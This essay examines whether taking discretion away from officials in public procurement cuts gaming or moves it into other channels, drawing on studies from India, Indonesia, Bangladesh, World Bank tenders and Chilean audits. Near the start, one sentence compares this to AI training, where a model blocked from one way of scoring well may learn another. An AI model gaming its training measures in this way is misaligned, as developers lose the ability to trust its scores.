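# Does removing human discretion eliminate gaming or move it elsewhere?

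## Why governments take decisions away from officials, and how gaming can move

Governments buy goods, collect duties, issue licences and pay benefits, and someone has to decide individual cases. Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among outcomes that the rules permit. Officials can use it to treat unusual cases sensibly, or to take bribes in return for favourable decisions. Partly to stop corruption, many governments have cut back discretion over the past few decades, replacing officials' judgement with electronic tenders, fixed formulas, random assignment and machine tests.

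Whether removing officials' discretion reduces gaming depends on what people do once the old opportunity is gone. Gaming means getting a favourable result from a rule or measure without doing what its makers wanted to reward. It includes bribery, but much of it is legal. A channel is one way of gaming a process, and displacement is a rise in gaming through one channel caused by closing another. The same question arises when training AI models, where developers block one way of scoring well without doing the task and then have to find out whether the model has learned another.

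Public procurement, meaning public bodies' purchases from private firms, is a good place to start, partly because it involves so much money. It accounts for about 13% of GDP and nearly 30% of government spending in OECD countries, most of which are rich, according to the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026).

### One tender, from need to payment

Suppose a regional health office wants new ambulances. Someone in the office decides that it needs ten rather than six and estimates the cost, which matters because in many countries purchases below a set value are exempt from the full procedure. Someone then picks the procedure, which might be an open tender or, if the office can invoke an exception, a direct award (a contract given to a chosen supplier without a competition). Someone writes the specification, including the engine, the wheelbase, the delivery date and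 how many ambulances a bidder must have sold before. The office publishes a notice and firms submit bids. A committee opens the bids, rejects those that miss a requirement, scores the rest and names a winner. Months later, an official checks the vehicles against the contract, accepts or refuses changes to the price, and authorises payment.

E-procurement moves the notice, the bids and often the choice of winner into an electronic system. The system holds the bids until the deadline and, where price alone decides, ranks them. A clerk can no longer mislay a rival's envelope, and a committee member can no longer shade a score. But a person still decides to buy ten ambulances, prices them, picks the procedure and writes the specification before any bid arrives, and a person still signs for the delivery.

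### The case for removing discretion, and the case against

The best-known argument for automating officials' decisions comes from the American policy scholar Robert Klitgaard. In *International Cooperation Against Corruption*, Klitgaard (1998) gives the formula C = M + D − A, meaning that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. Corruption tends to appear where a person or organisation has sole control of a good, decides who gets it and how much, and answers to nobody. He also treats corruption as a calculation, in which many officials will give in when bribes are large, detection is unlikely and penalties are small. If an official no longer makes the decision, there is nothing to gain from bribing them for it.

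Klitgaard uses the formula as a checklist for finding an institution's weak points, and its letters don't stand for measured quantities. Discretion is probably the easiest term for a minister to reduce, because a ministry can buy a tender platform. Nobody will set up a second health office to compete with the first, and decent auditors and courts take years to build.

Officials can also judge badly without being bribed. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe the old Dutch student grants office, where staff sometimes gave girls less than boys on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for a degree. A formula based only on parental income would prevent both kinds of judgement.

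Klitgaard wrote that official discretion must be "clarified" but did not call for abolishing it. He warned that a campaign against corruption can create so much red tape that it costs more than it saves.

Steven Kelman's work centres on that worry. He ran the US federal procurement policy office from 1993 to 1997 and led the effort to cut its rules, so he is not neutral. *Remaking Federal Procurement* accepts that a good rule will sometimes give a bad answer. A speed limit holds back the careful driver but is still worth having, because it is about right most of the time. Kelman argues that many procurement rules were not right even most of the time. Rule-makers wanted to stop the occasional crook and accepted that ordinary decisions would be worse. Officials had to refuse a bid that came five minutes late, even if the bidder's computer had crashed, because a late bidder might have seen leaked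 prices. By an unwritten rule, they also ignored how well a supplier had performed last time, since that judgement could hide favouritism, and bidders overpromised as a result.

Kelman's example of the Defense Department's chocolate chip cookie mix shows how such rules multiply. Buyers had to take the lowest bid, so they had to define exactly what they were buying. Each time a low bidder cut a corner, they added a requirement. Eventually ordinary food companies could not or would not meet the specification, which left only firms that existed to sell to the government, generally at high cost. The records of such a tender would look much like those of a corrupt one, with few bidders and a very peculiar specification, even if nobody had taken a bribe.

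In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2019) tested Kelman's view on US federal contracts awarded between 2006 and 2016. Buyers could use a lighter procedure for contracts below a threshold, which rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2011. Contracts clustered just below the threshold. Those subject to the heavier rules performed worse, as measured by delays, cost overruns and contract changes. In Carril's model, officials who pursue their agency's interests make over 82% of purchases. When that share is high, tight rules mostly hinder officials who were already doing the job properly.

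That estimate applies to only one country. Kelman concedes in a footnote that the argument for rules regains its force where abuse is common. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many officials in a given place are corrupt or careless, which no general theory can determine.

### Who holds the discretion after automation

Bovens and Zouridis think that automation passes much of officials' discretion to other people, whereas both arguments depend on the assumption that it removes discretion. In the 1960s, computers in the Dutch grants office stored records and printed officials' decisions. By the early 1980s officials could in practice only accept or reject what the computer proposed, and after a 1986 law they typed in forms while the software did the rest. Speeding fines were automated too. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could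 reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Afterwards a camera photographed the number plate and a computer issued a fixed fine.

Someone still has to turn the statute into software, deciding which definitions apply, what vague terms mean and which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis regard these designers as the new equivalents of the officials who once dealt with the public. A designer's odd reading of a rule affects every applicant, not just the students who came to one official's desk. The designers of the Dutch student finance system, for example, built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court did not accept.

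The claim covers large agencies that process thousands of routine cases under detailed law. It concerns lawful power and does not suggest that the designers took bribes. A health office that occasionally buys ambulances is a rather different case. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) have since qualified their claim in *Automated Discretion*, noting that in complex areas of law, staff can still influence a case through the data they enter. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar's finding that front-line staff kept their discretion but that it had become hidden. In Klitgaard's terms, discretion (D) might then hold steady while accountability (A) falls, the opposite of what the reformers wanted.

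### Five places gaming can go

An official who wants a particular firm to win an ambulance contract can manipulate the specification, the estimated value or the data entered. This is called upstream manipulation because it happens before the automated step. For example, the official can require a wheelbase that only one manufacturer offers, and the system will correctly rank the only qualifying bid first. The electronic record looks orderly, but the tender may draw only one bid, which is why investigators treat single bidding as a warning sign.

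Officials can also keep a purchase out of the system through a direct award, a declared emergency or an estimate just under the threshold. *Subverting Corruption* (Klitgaard 2000) describes a real health agency under the made-up name PHS. Competitive bidding had once been the norm for 90% of its contracts. After a political scandal brought in new managers, the figure fell below half, and officials declared the rest "emergencies" and awarded them without competition. In the remaining tenders, they tailored specifications to favoured suppliers, and they approved cost overruns in return for bribes. The case shows three places gaming can move to, but it is weak evidence of displacement because nobody at PHS had closed a channel. Its safeguards failed together, and every kind of abuse grew at once.

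Bidders can also rig bids without an official's help, by agreeing among themselves who will win or at what price. The OECD distinguishes this horizontal relationship among competitors from the vertical one between a bidder and an official. A platform that constrains officials may do nothing to stop collusion among bidders, and may even help a cartel, since published bids let its members check on each other.

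The people who run the software may also be able to read a sealed bid before the deadline or alter a record after it. Tampering with a bid is fraud, whereas the power that Bovens and Zouridis describe, interpreting a statute, is part of somebody's job. But a small technical staff holds both powers, and few outsiders can check its work. An administrator with the right access could in principle spoil any tender on the platform, while a dishonest committee member could spoil one.

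Finally, gaming can move to the period after the contract is awarded. A firm can win by bidding less than the ambulances will cost it, then recover the difference through contract changes that a friendly official approves. Or it can deliver worse ambulances than it promised. The OECD lists unjustified contract changes, cost overruns and tolerance of poor performance among the risks at this stage, none of which appear in bidding records.

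### The displacement rate

The displacement rate is the increase in harm through other channels divided by the reduction in harm through the closed one. A rate of 0 means no displacement, and a rate of 1 means full displacement. Suppose the health office moves to electronic tenders and an all-seeing auditor could record its yearly losses.

| Channel | Before (millions) | After (millions) | Change |
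|---|---|---|---|
| Biased scoring (closed) | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Direct awards | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Overruns after award | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | −4 |

The rate is (3 + 1) / 8, or 0.5. The office could truthfully announce that losses from biased scoring had fallen by 80%, although its total losses had fallen by about 29%. At a rate of 1, the reform would have left total losses unchanged, and above 1 it would have increased them.

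The top of the fraction should include only the increase that the closure caused. If losses from direct awards also rose by 1 million in a similar region that kept paper tenders, then 1 million of the 3 million would probably have occurred without the closure, and the rate drops to 3/8, or about 0.38.

The first row of the table would look the same at any of these rates, so a fall in gaming through the closed channel shows little about total gaming. In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) studied a Philippine customs reform that cracked down on one method of avoiding import duties. The crackdown applied only to shipments from some countries, so shipments from other countries could serve as a control group. Importers used the targeted method less, but they switched to another method so much that Yang could not reject the hypothesis that total duty avoidance was unchanged. This result is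 consistent with a rate of 1 but does not prove it. Yang also found more displacement for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes, which is consistent with importers weighing a fixed cost of switching against the duty at stake.

Displacement can also change the kind of harm. *Displacing corruption*, a study of a programme of tariff cuts, links the cuts to a 60% decline in bribes for tariff evasion. But the average bribe per transaction rose by 70%, and officials shifted from colluding with importers to extorting money from them. Firms that faced more extortion tended to buy more of their inputs at home. The two percentages measure different things, so they cannot be combined into a single displacement rate, and a tally of bribes would leave out the cost of the changed purchasing.

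### Measuring what people hide

No real auditor has the information in the table above. In *Corruption*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Olken points out that researchers cannot just ask people how corrupt they are. They can survey perceptions, but these may improve merely because the most visible channel of corruption has closed. They can observe payments directly, as researchers did with the bribes that truck drivers pay in Indonesia, but this covers only the channel they are watching. They can also compare two measures of the same thing.

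That last approach is best suited to detecting displacement because the researcher need not know which way the money went. VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research, describes studies that estimate what a project would cost without corruption and compare that with the actual cost. For the ambulances, a researcher could compare the price the government paid with what private hospitals pay for the same vehicle. The gap would include overcharging through either a cartel or a padded contract change. It would also include losses from incompetence, and it would miss poor quality, such as an ambulance that breaks down in its first winter, so the researcher must also measure quality. As in Yang's study, the researcher also needs a comparison group that the reform did not affect.

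Warning signs in procurement data are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The share of EU procedures with a single bid rose from about 23.5% in 2011 to over 40% in 2021, according to European Court of Auditors figures cited by the OECD. Favouritism could explain some of that rise, but so could a shortage of suppliers or a specification like the one for cookie mix. In Italian data, common indicators such as the number of bidders predicted little on their own, but predicted much better when researchers added information on subcontracting and geography.

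Studies of procurement reform have often lacked the data needed to measure its effects. Telgen, van der Krift and Wake (2016), in *Public Procurement Reform*, reviewed 48 studies from developing countries and found none that reported hard evidence of a reform's direct effects. There were no comparable figures from before and after the reforms, and governments had usually introduced several changes at once, so nobody could separate their effects. Studies can also end too soon. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, found that the effects of anti-corruption policies often weaken as officials find other ways to profit. A study that ends a few months after a policy starts may therefore record the drop in the old form of corruption but miss the new forms that develop later.

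## Electronic tenders for roads in India and Indonesia

India and Indonesia moved public works tenders online region by region, without changing the rules for choosing a winner. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) compared regions that had switched with regions still on paper. It found no detectable fall in prices, but better roads in India and fewer late construction projects in Indonesia. Firms from outside the area also won contracts more often.

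### What changed for a road contractor

India launched a rural road programme in 2000 with federal money, and each state's road department awarded the contracts. Under the paper system, a contractor had to find the notice in a newspaper, collect the detailed documents from a government office and go back to hand in a bid. Engineers decided which bidders had the training, equipment and experience for the job, and the lowest bidder among those who passed won the contract.

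Each step gave somebody a chance to keep a contractor out. Contractors reported that people physically stopped them from bidding, and that officials lost bids, altered them or looked at them early. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues examined 188 contracts that the state of Uttar Pradesh awarded on paper. Of these, 155 received only one bid. In 24 of the other 33, officials disqualified every firm but one. They never disqualified a firm and still left two or more to compete on price. Officials protecting a chosen winner would produce this pattern, although weak local firms might account for some of it.

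After a state switched to electronic tenders, contractors could search for tenders and upload their bids online. Unless someone tampered with the portal, officials could not see bidders' names, or see or change their prices, until they had finished the technical check. Engineers could still disqualify firms.

From 2004, Indonesia's Ministry of Public Works let firms register their interest, download documents and ask questions online, but a regulation still required them to deliver the final bid by hand. The ministry generally awards construction contracts to the lowest qualified bidder. For consulting contracts, such as engineering design, it uses a formula that combines price with a technical score.

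### Comparing regions that switched at different times

The researchers gathered records of 35,610 Indian road contracts from 2000 to 2009, a period in which nine of 27 states and territories switched. For Indonesia they had more than 14,000 contracts from 2004 to 2008, from the ministry's headquarters and 33 provincial offices. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in regions that switched with the change over the same years in regions that had not. Suppose the share of sound roads rises from 70% to 85% in a state that switches, and from 70% to 75% in states still on paper. The estimated effect is then 10 percentage points, not 15. In regression form:

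outcome = region effect + year effect + μ × e-procurement + controls + error

The region effect accounts for lasting differences between regions, and the year effect for changes common to all of them. The controls are the official cost estimate and, in India, the length of the road. The coefficient μ is the effect of e-procurement.

In Indonesia, some contracts stayed on paper after a province had adopted electronic tendering, and officials may have chosen which ones. The researchers therefore based their estimates on when each province adopted the system, not on whether a particular contract was tendered electronically. Adoption raised the share of electronic tenders by about 36 percentage points for construction and 49 for consulting, so the researchers scaled up their estimates to get the effect per electronic contract.

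Three Indian states kept using paper tenders for contracts below a certain value. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues counted these contracts as electronic because the new system might have affected which contracts fell below the threshold. This helps in studying displacement because the estimated effect of the reform includes any harm that moved into small paper contracts.

The method assumes that regions would have followed similar trends if none had switched. Governments did not choose the order at random. The first Indian state to switch, Andhra Pradesh, was a technological leader, and Indonesia started with Java. The researchers found no significant change in budgets or in the number of contracts when regions switched, and early changes in contract values did not predict when a region would switch. These checks are fairly weak. The number of Indian contracts fell by an estimated 54 per state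 per year, from an average of 139, with a standard error of 61, so the researchers could have missed a large change. The check on early changes covered two years of contract values and did not cover road quality.

### The estimates

The table gives the main results from Lewis-Faupel and colleagues, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard error. Price changes are approximate percentages, and "points" means percentage points.

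| Outcome | Indian roads | Indonesian construction | Indonesian consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract price | +1.8% (2.3) | −4.9% (4.7) | −2.3% (2.2) |
| Final payment | −2.5% (3.2) | no data | no data |
| Finished late | +0.1 points (6.7) | −16.1 points (8.9) | +34.8 points (23.1) |
| Finished road passes first inspection | +12.3 points (4.5) | no data | no data |
| Winner from the same district or province | −10.8 points (2.9) | −3.6 points (5.7) | −23.3 points (13.3) |
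| Number of bids | +0.4 (p = 0.73) | +0.4 (1.5) | −0.2 (0.3) |

The price result is firmest for India, where the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall in contract prices of more than 2.7%. For Indonesian construction, the interval rules out only falls of more than 14.1%, so the ministry could have saved 10% without the study detecting it. Final payments in India include overruns and contract changes, and their interval runs from a fall of 8.7% to a rise of 3.7%. A large shift of gaming into overruns would probably have raised payments by more than 3.7%.

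The quality data are unusually good because retired engineers from other states inspected randomly chosen roads and graded each one satisfactory or unsatisfactory, in the same way whether the state had bought the road on paper or online. Of finished roads bought on paper, 83% passed their first inspection, and e-procurement added about 12 percentage points. But only 1,783 of the 11,350 inspected road packages were complete. Across all inspected packages, the estimated gain was 1.1 points, with a standard error of 2.8. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues argue that half-built roads are hard to grade, and they found no sign that contractors abandoned more projects after the switch. Their explanation is reasonable, but the 12-point gain still rests on less than a sixth of the inspected packages.

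The evidence on delays is weaker. About 5% of Indonesian construction projects finished on time under the paper system and about 20% under the electronic one, but the estimated increase is significant only at the 10% level. The ratio of actual to planned construction time did not detectably fall. For consulting projects, the estimated effect is more delay, but it is very imprecise.

### How easier entry could improve roads without cutting prices

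Lewis-Faupel and colleagues think electronic tenders helped mainly by letting better contractors in. Suppose the government estimates that a road will cost 100. A local firm bids 97 and spends 80 on a thin surface that soon breaks up. A better-equipped firm from the next district, which can build a sound road for 85, sees the notice online and bids 96. The price hardly changes, but the government gets a much better road. Prices might fall further if several such firms competed, but in the four Indian states with bidding data, an average of fewer than two bidders per tender passed the technical check.

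To test this explanation, the researchers estimated each contractor's typical performance, then checked whether e-procurement shifted work towards contractors with better records. In India, the change in winners accounted for 9.7 points of the improvement in the first inspection grade, or about four-fifths of the total. On a stricter measure, the worst grade that any inspector gave, it accounted for a little over half of the improvement. In Indonesian construction, it explained about a third of the fall in late projects, so most of that gain came from the same contractors doing better.

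In India, electronic tenders changed which firms won, and the new winners built better roads. The link between new winners and better work is less clear in Indonesia. Construction projects became more punctual there, but outside firms won noticeably more often only in consulting, and even that estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues point out that engineers are easier to move between provinces than asphalt plants. That explains why outsiders gained in consulting, but not why construction became more punctual. The outside consultants were also mostly established firms. Under e-procurement, the winner was 41 percentage points more likely to have already won a contract in 2004.

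Better roads do not show that bribery fell. In a 2014 working paper, Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues set out what should happen when different kinds of corruption end. If the most efficient firm can afford the largest bribe, it wins anyway, and ending bribery should lower the price without changing the winner or the quality. The Indian results do not match this pattern. They fit better with a scheme in which an official reads the bids and lets a favoured firm resubmit just below the lowest one. The firm wins at a normal-looking price and makes its profit by building badly. Hiding prices from officials would stop this, and quality could rise while prices stayed the same. But the results fit just as well if nobody was corrupt and good firms had previously not heard about the tenders.

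### Surviving collusion and other explanations

Bidders may also have kept colluding. In Indonesian construction, the number of firms registering an interest rose from about 17 to 42 per tender, although this estimate too is significant only at the 10% level. The number of bids barely changed. Firms may have registered only to read the tender documents, which they couldn't get otherwise. But a cartel could also have bought off or frightened away the newcomers before they delivered their bids by hand. Flat prices are consistent with this. Collusion alone wouldn't explain why quality improved, though a cartel that admitted some better firms might produce both flat prices and higher quality.

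The roads may instead have improved because states that adopted e-procurement were also improving their road departments in other ways. A state could not easily have softened its own grades, because the inspectors came from elsewhere, but it could have improved the roads by supervising building sites more closely. Closer supervision would mainly have made existing contractors work better, whereas most of the Indian gain came from a change of contractors. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since closer supervision might also have discouraged bad firms from bidding.

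### Bribes, specifications and missing roads

The researchers did not observe bribes or tailored specifications, so nobody can use their results to calculate a displacement rate. They think tailoring was unlikely to matter much in India, because national guidelines largely fix how the roads must be built. This makes India a favourable case for electronic tendering, since officials had little room to move favouritism into the specification. An office buying ambulances or software would have far more room. Officials in both countries also kept their discretion over technical disqualification, and the study does not estimate whether they used it more after the switch.

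*Building connections* (Lehne, Shapiro and Vanden Eynde, 2018) found favouritism in the same Indian road programme by looking at close elections, where chance largely decides who wins. The share of contractors with the same surname as the winning politician rose from 4% in the term before the election to 7% in the term after. Political interference also made roads more expensive and more likely never to be built. These results show a kind of loss that an average inspection grade could easily miss, though they do not test e-procurement.

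State politicians had no formal role in the programme, a rule meant to limit corruption. According to Princeton University (2018), where Shapiro works, the researchers suspect that the rule may have backfired, because voters who think their representative has nothing to do with roads will not punish them when a road is missing. This hypothesis describes how a rule could remove politicians' official discretion but leave their influence in place and make them less accountable for using it.

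### Later evidence from Bangladesh

Bangladesh began introducing e-procurement in 2011, and two studies there found lower prices. Under the paper system, intimidation was blatant. One bidder told the World Bank (2023), which supported the reform, that "political muscle men" used to try to stop firms from bidding.

Abdallah (2015), in *Effect of Electronic Public Procurement*, studied 6,651 purchases by the agency that builds local roads and bridges, whose district offices adopted e-procurement at different speeds. After allowing for district, year and project size, he found that it cut contract prices by about 12% relative to the agency's cost estimates. Having more bidders was associated with lower prices only where there were few bidders to begin with. Abdallah takes this as a hint that the savings came more from local firms that thugs had previously kept away than from outsiders, but he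 says it is not a robust test.

*Introducing E-Procurement in Bangladesh* (Blum, Datta and colleagues, 2023), a World Bank working paper, matched electronic contracts from 2011 to 2016 with paper ones from the same buyer and year. Electronic tenders drew about two more bidders, and the chance of a single bid fell by 8 to 14 percentage points. Firms' discounts grew by 7 to 8 percentage points. Matching is less convincing than a staggered rollout because officials may have put easier contracts online in ways the data do not record.

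Both studies, like that of Lewis-Faupel and colleagues, found that e-procurement opens up bidding, with more bids in Bangladesh and different winners in India. The price results partly conflict. A 12% fall is within the confidence interval for Indonesian construction but outside those for Indian roads and Indonesian consulting. Abdallah had no reliable data on quality, so some of the saving may have come from worse work. Officials can also create an apparent discount by padding the cost estimate.

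Firms may also bid low and make up the lost money after they win. Blum and colleagues warn that rent-seeking may have moved to contract implementation, which was still mostly on paper. Abdallah found a little evidence against this. None of 53 finished electronic projects had gone over the contract price, while 19 of 329 paper ones had, by trivial amounts. But the electronic sample is small, and projects that finish early are probably the simple ones.

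Transparency International Bangladesh, an anti-corruption group, found that under electronic tendering people no longer snatched tender boxes or blocked offices, but collusion and political influence still helped decide who won, according to a report covered by The Daily Star's *Public Procurement Contracts*. The group's *E-GP in Bangladesh* (2025), which covers purchases from 2012 to 2024, reports that the top 5% of contractors took 61% of contract value in the ten largest ministries, often through joint ventures, and that their share had grown in most ministries.

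Those figures have no comparison group, and easier entry could itself explain part of the rise. If many small firms join a market, the top 5% includes more firms and so takes a larger share, even if no large firm has gained anything. The pattern in the city of Chattogram is harder to explain innocently. About 63% of its contracts drew a single bid, according to The Daily Star's *Tk 60,000cr contracts awarded in 11 years based on single bids*, and all ten of the city's top contractors changed when the mayor did.

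## Tighter rules in World Bank tenders and tighter audits in Chile

The studies of electronic tenders in India, Indonesia and Bangladesh mostly measured what happened inside the tenders, and they offer little evidence about purchases that officials kept out of open competition. Researchers can study both in contracts funded by World Bank loans, because in 2003 the Bank tightened its rules for open tenders and left its less competitive procedures largely unchanged. Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas (2020), in *Anti-corruption in aid-funded procurement*, used contracts from more than 100 countries over 12 years to examine whether the reform reduced corruption or moved it elsewhere.

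### What the World Bank changed

When the World Bank lends money for a water system, the borrowing government runs the tenders under the Bank's rules. For projects approved after 1 November 2003, buyers had to advertise tenders electronically, make more use of e-procurement, and draw up procurement plans. The Bank also reviewed buyers' reasons before they could reject every bid, and bidders became subject to audit.

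Most of this affected only open tenders. Little changed for a buyer who awarded a contract directly, asked a few suppliers for quotes (which the Bank calls "shopping") or invited a limited list of international bidders. Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas class all three as non-competitive procedures, called "closed procedures" here.

Projects already under way kept the old rules. Because a project lasts 5.6 years on average, officials ran tenders under both sets of rules for years. The researchers had data on 30,290 contracts for goods and construction, about half under each set. They used propensity score matching to pair old-rules contracts with new-rules ones that had a similar estimated probability of falling under the new rules. A statistical model estimated this probability from the contract's year, sector and value, and from how often the country and the buyer had shown warning signs before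 the reform.

Matching can't remove the difference in project age. An old-rules contract awarded in 2007 came from a project at least three years old, while that year's new-rules contracts came from younger projects. Buyers may well behave differently late in a project, for instance by going back to a supplier they already have. The same officials also tend to stay with a project throughout, so many contracts may reflect the habits of a few people.

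### Warning signs in place of corruption

Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas measured corruption indirectly, using red flags, mainly single bids. They also counted closed procedures, firms that won repeatedly, and contracts signed within 14 days of the award. In theory, a contract signed in haste has vague terms, which let the supplier deliver poor work without penalty.

Governments use such signs too. The Open Contracting Partnership (2024), which promotes open procurement data, describes a system in the Dominican Republic that monitors 21 of them in real time.

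It is less clear how well single bids track corruption. In *Controlling Corruption in Development Aid*, a companion study of the same reform, Dávid-Barrett, Fazekas and colleagues (2020) compared countries' rates of single bidding with three indices of perceived corruption. The correlations had the expected sign but were very weak, between 0.11 and 0.20 in size. Perceptions are a poor measure of corruption, and Bank-funded contracts may be cleaner or dirtier than a country's other purchases, so weak correlations don't prove that single bids are uninformative. But single bids can have innocent causes, and a corrupt official can easily avoid one by having a friend's firm submit a losing bid.

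Kenny and Musatova (2010), in *'Red flags of corruption' in world bank projects*, looked for 13 common signs of corruption in a small sample of water and sanitation contracts. Almost every contract had at least one sign, and suspect contracts did not have notably more than the others. In response, Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas use only a few signs, mostly about competition, and do not combine them into a score.

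Officials also know which signs investigators watch. In *Corruption red flags in public procurement*, Decarolis and Giorgiantonio (2022) compared signs in Italian roadwork contracts with police records of whether an owner or top manager of the winning firm had been investigated for corruption-related crimes. The most closely watched signs were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with such investigations. Tenders that invoked "urgency", for example, went to investigated firms less often. The researchers argue that corrupt officials avoid the obvious tools because they expect scrutiny. If so, a well-known sign may become less common because officials have switched to other methods, and studies that track the sign will record the fall as success.

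### What fell and what rose

The table shows the matched estimates from Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas. Changes are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Some changes differ slightly from the result of subtracting the figures shown because of rounding.

| Share of contracts | Old rules | New rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bid, all procedures | 22.4% | 18.7% | −3.8 (−6.8 to −0.8) |
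| Single bid, open tenders only | 18.5% | 10.0% | −8.5 (−11.2 to −5.8) |
| Single bid, closed procedures only | 67.3% | 81.0% | +13.7 (4.4 to 23.0) |
| Closed procedure used | 7.3% | 9.6% | +2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
| Signed within 14 days | 25.0% | 29.4% | +4.5 (3.0 to 5.9) |
| Winner won more than once | 71.8% | 65.4% | −6.4 (−7.9 to −5.0) |

In open tenders, where the new rules applied most directly, single bidding fell by almost half. The companion study found that the overall fall in single bidding was concentrated in countries with weak state capacity, where the Bank's rules probably added most to what the government already did.

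Meanwhile, buyers used closed procedures more, and those procedures more often drew only one bid. The increase in single bids is less certain, because data on the number of bids run only to 2008, which left 168 closed contracts in each group. Closed procedures also include both direct contracts, which have one bidder by design, and requests for several quotes. A shift from quotes to direct contracts would raise the share of single bids even if nobody abused either procedure more than before.

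### How much of the gain was lost

These figures allow a rough displacement rate, if a single bid stands in for harm. Take 100 contracts under each set of rules:

- Open tenders with a single bid fell from 17.1 (18.5% of 92.7) to 9.0 (10.0% of 90.4), a drop of 8.1.
- Closed procedures with a single bid rose from 4.9 (67.3% of 7.3) to 7.8 (81.0% of 9.6), an increase of 2.9.

The rate is 2.9 / 8.1, or roughly 0.35. About half of the increase comes from buyers using closed procedures more often, and the rest from the higher share of single bids within those procedures.

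The separate estimate for all procedures puts the net fall in single bids at 3.8 per 100 contracts. This implies that displacement cancelled 4.3 of the 8.1, a higher rate of about 0.53. The two rates differ because the researchers matched different sets of contracts for each estimate. The first rate ranges from about 0.1 to 0.8 when its three inputs are set at the ends of their confidence intervals. Displacement therefore probably cancelled between a third and a half of the gain, though this is very uncertain, and on this measure the reform still did some good.

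Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas are more pessimistic. They conclude that the net benefit "may be nil", and in an article for GI-ACE, an anti-corruption research programme, they call the net effect "at best ambiguous". They give weight to hasty signatures and to foreign firms' share of contracts, which fell from 15.8% to 13.7% although wider access should have raised it. Counting each extra hasty signature as equal to a single bid would raise the rate from 0.35 to about 0.9. That seems to give a weak sign too much weight, because a quarter of contracts were signed hastily under the old rules and a buyer who signs promptly may just be efficient.

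A stronger reason for pessimism is that some single-bid contracts may do more harm than others. An open tender that drew only one bid at least gave rivals a chance to see the notice. If a single-bid contract under a closed procedure did nearly three times as much harm as one in an open tender, displacement would have cancelled the whole gain, but nobody has measured that ratio. The data also leave out contract performance and the smaller contracts that the Bank reviewed only afterwards, so any gaming that moved there would make the true rate higher.

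### How Chile's audits weighed on auctions

These data also don't show why buyers moved to closed procedures. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023), a study of government audits in Chile, comes closer to explaining a similar shift. It found that audits made public bodies buy less through open auctions and more through direct contracts. The government wanted the opposite, and the result surprised the leaders of the comptroller's office, which runs the audits.

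In a Chilean auction, a hospital or town hall publishes its selection criteria on a national online platform, any qualified firm can bid, and the bid with the most points for price and quality wins. For a direct contract, the procurement officer picks the supplier and cites one of 21 permitted justifications, such as an emergency or the lack of another supplier. About 80% of direct contracts require only one quote. Auctions made up 64% of spending in 2011 and 2012, and direct contracts 18%. Most of the rest went through framework agreements, in which public bodies order from a list that a central agency has negotiated.

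The auditors' checklist had 53 possible checks aimed especially at auctions and four to seven aimed at direct contracts. Ordinary audit reports listed only the infractions, so the researchers persuaded the comptroller to run extra audits in 2015 in which auditors also recorded every check. These covered 105 contracts at 18 public bodies. On average, auditors made about 19 checks on a direct contract and found 1.8 infractions, compared with about 51 checks and 4.5 infractions for an auction. Auctions were also twice as likely to lead to a formal investigation of the people responsible (24% against 12%).

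The gap in checks hardly changed when the researchers compared contracts of similar size for similar products, so it does not seem to arise because auctions involved harder purchases. About 90% of the gap came from the stage of choosing a supplier, where the two procedures differ, and very little from the delivery stage, where they are much the same. Both procedures produced about nine infractions per 100 checks, so officers do not seem to have been more careless when they ran auctions, which simply had more steps in which auditors could find a mistake.

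### Comparing public bodies on either side of a secret cutoff

Auditors don't choose their targets at random, so a plain comparison of audited and unaudited bodies would mislead. But in 2011 and 2012, the comptroller scored each medium-risk public body for importance, based on things like its budget and staff, and used cutoffs in the score to help decide whom to audit. A hospital just above a cutoff was much like one just below it, but was 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. The bodies didn't know the score existed, so they couldn't adjust it. Comparing bodies just above and just below a cutoff is called a regression discontinuity design.

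Bodies just above the cutoff spent 7 to 9 percentage points less of their budget through auctions that year and 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts. Total spending and the mix of products did not detectably change. The audits covered purchases from earlier years, so officers were changing how they made new ones.

Those figures measure the effect of being above the cutoff, which only sometimes led to an audit. Scaling them up suggests that an audit moved 34 to 41 percentage points of spending into direct contracts. Gerardino and colleagues consider this quite large and don't rely on it, because the jump in audits at the cutoff is statistically too weak to support the calculation. When they included two further cutoffs, where audit rates jumped less, the increase in direct contracts was only 2 to 4 points, so the size of the shift is much less certain than its direction.

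Gerardino and colleagues report in an appendix that over half of the increase came from contracts that officers justified as emergencies. These contracts made up about 1% of spending just below the cutoff and 4 to 5 percentage points more just above it. The switch involved mainly contracts of above-average size, so officers were not only avoiding auctions for small purchases. In the following year the effect was about half as large and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Many of the bodies below the cutoff had been audited themselves by then, and officers also pass on what they learn to colleagues elsewhere.

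The change reduced the share of purchases going to firms that had not sold to the same body in the previous four years. Their share fell by 2 to 5 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. Large firms and firms from other regions also won a smaller share. Prices rose by 10% to 15% among products that the researchers could compare, but this result is only suggestive because the sample was narrow. Purchases with clear units, such as litres or kilograms, made up about 2% of spending, and from these the researchers kept only the products with the larger shifts in procedure.

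### Corruption or avoiding paperwork

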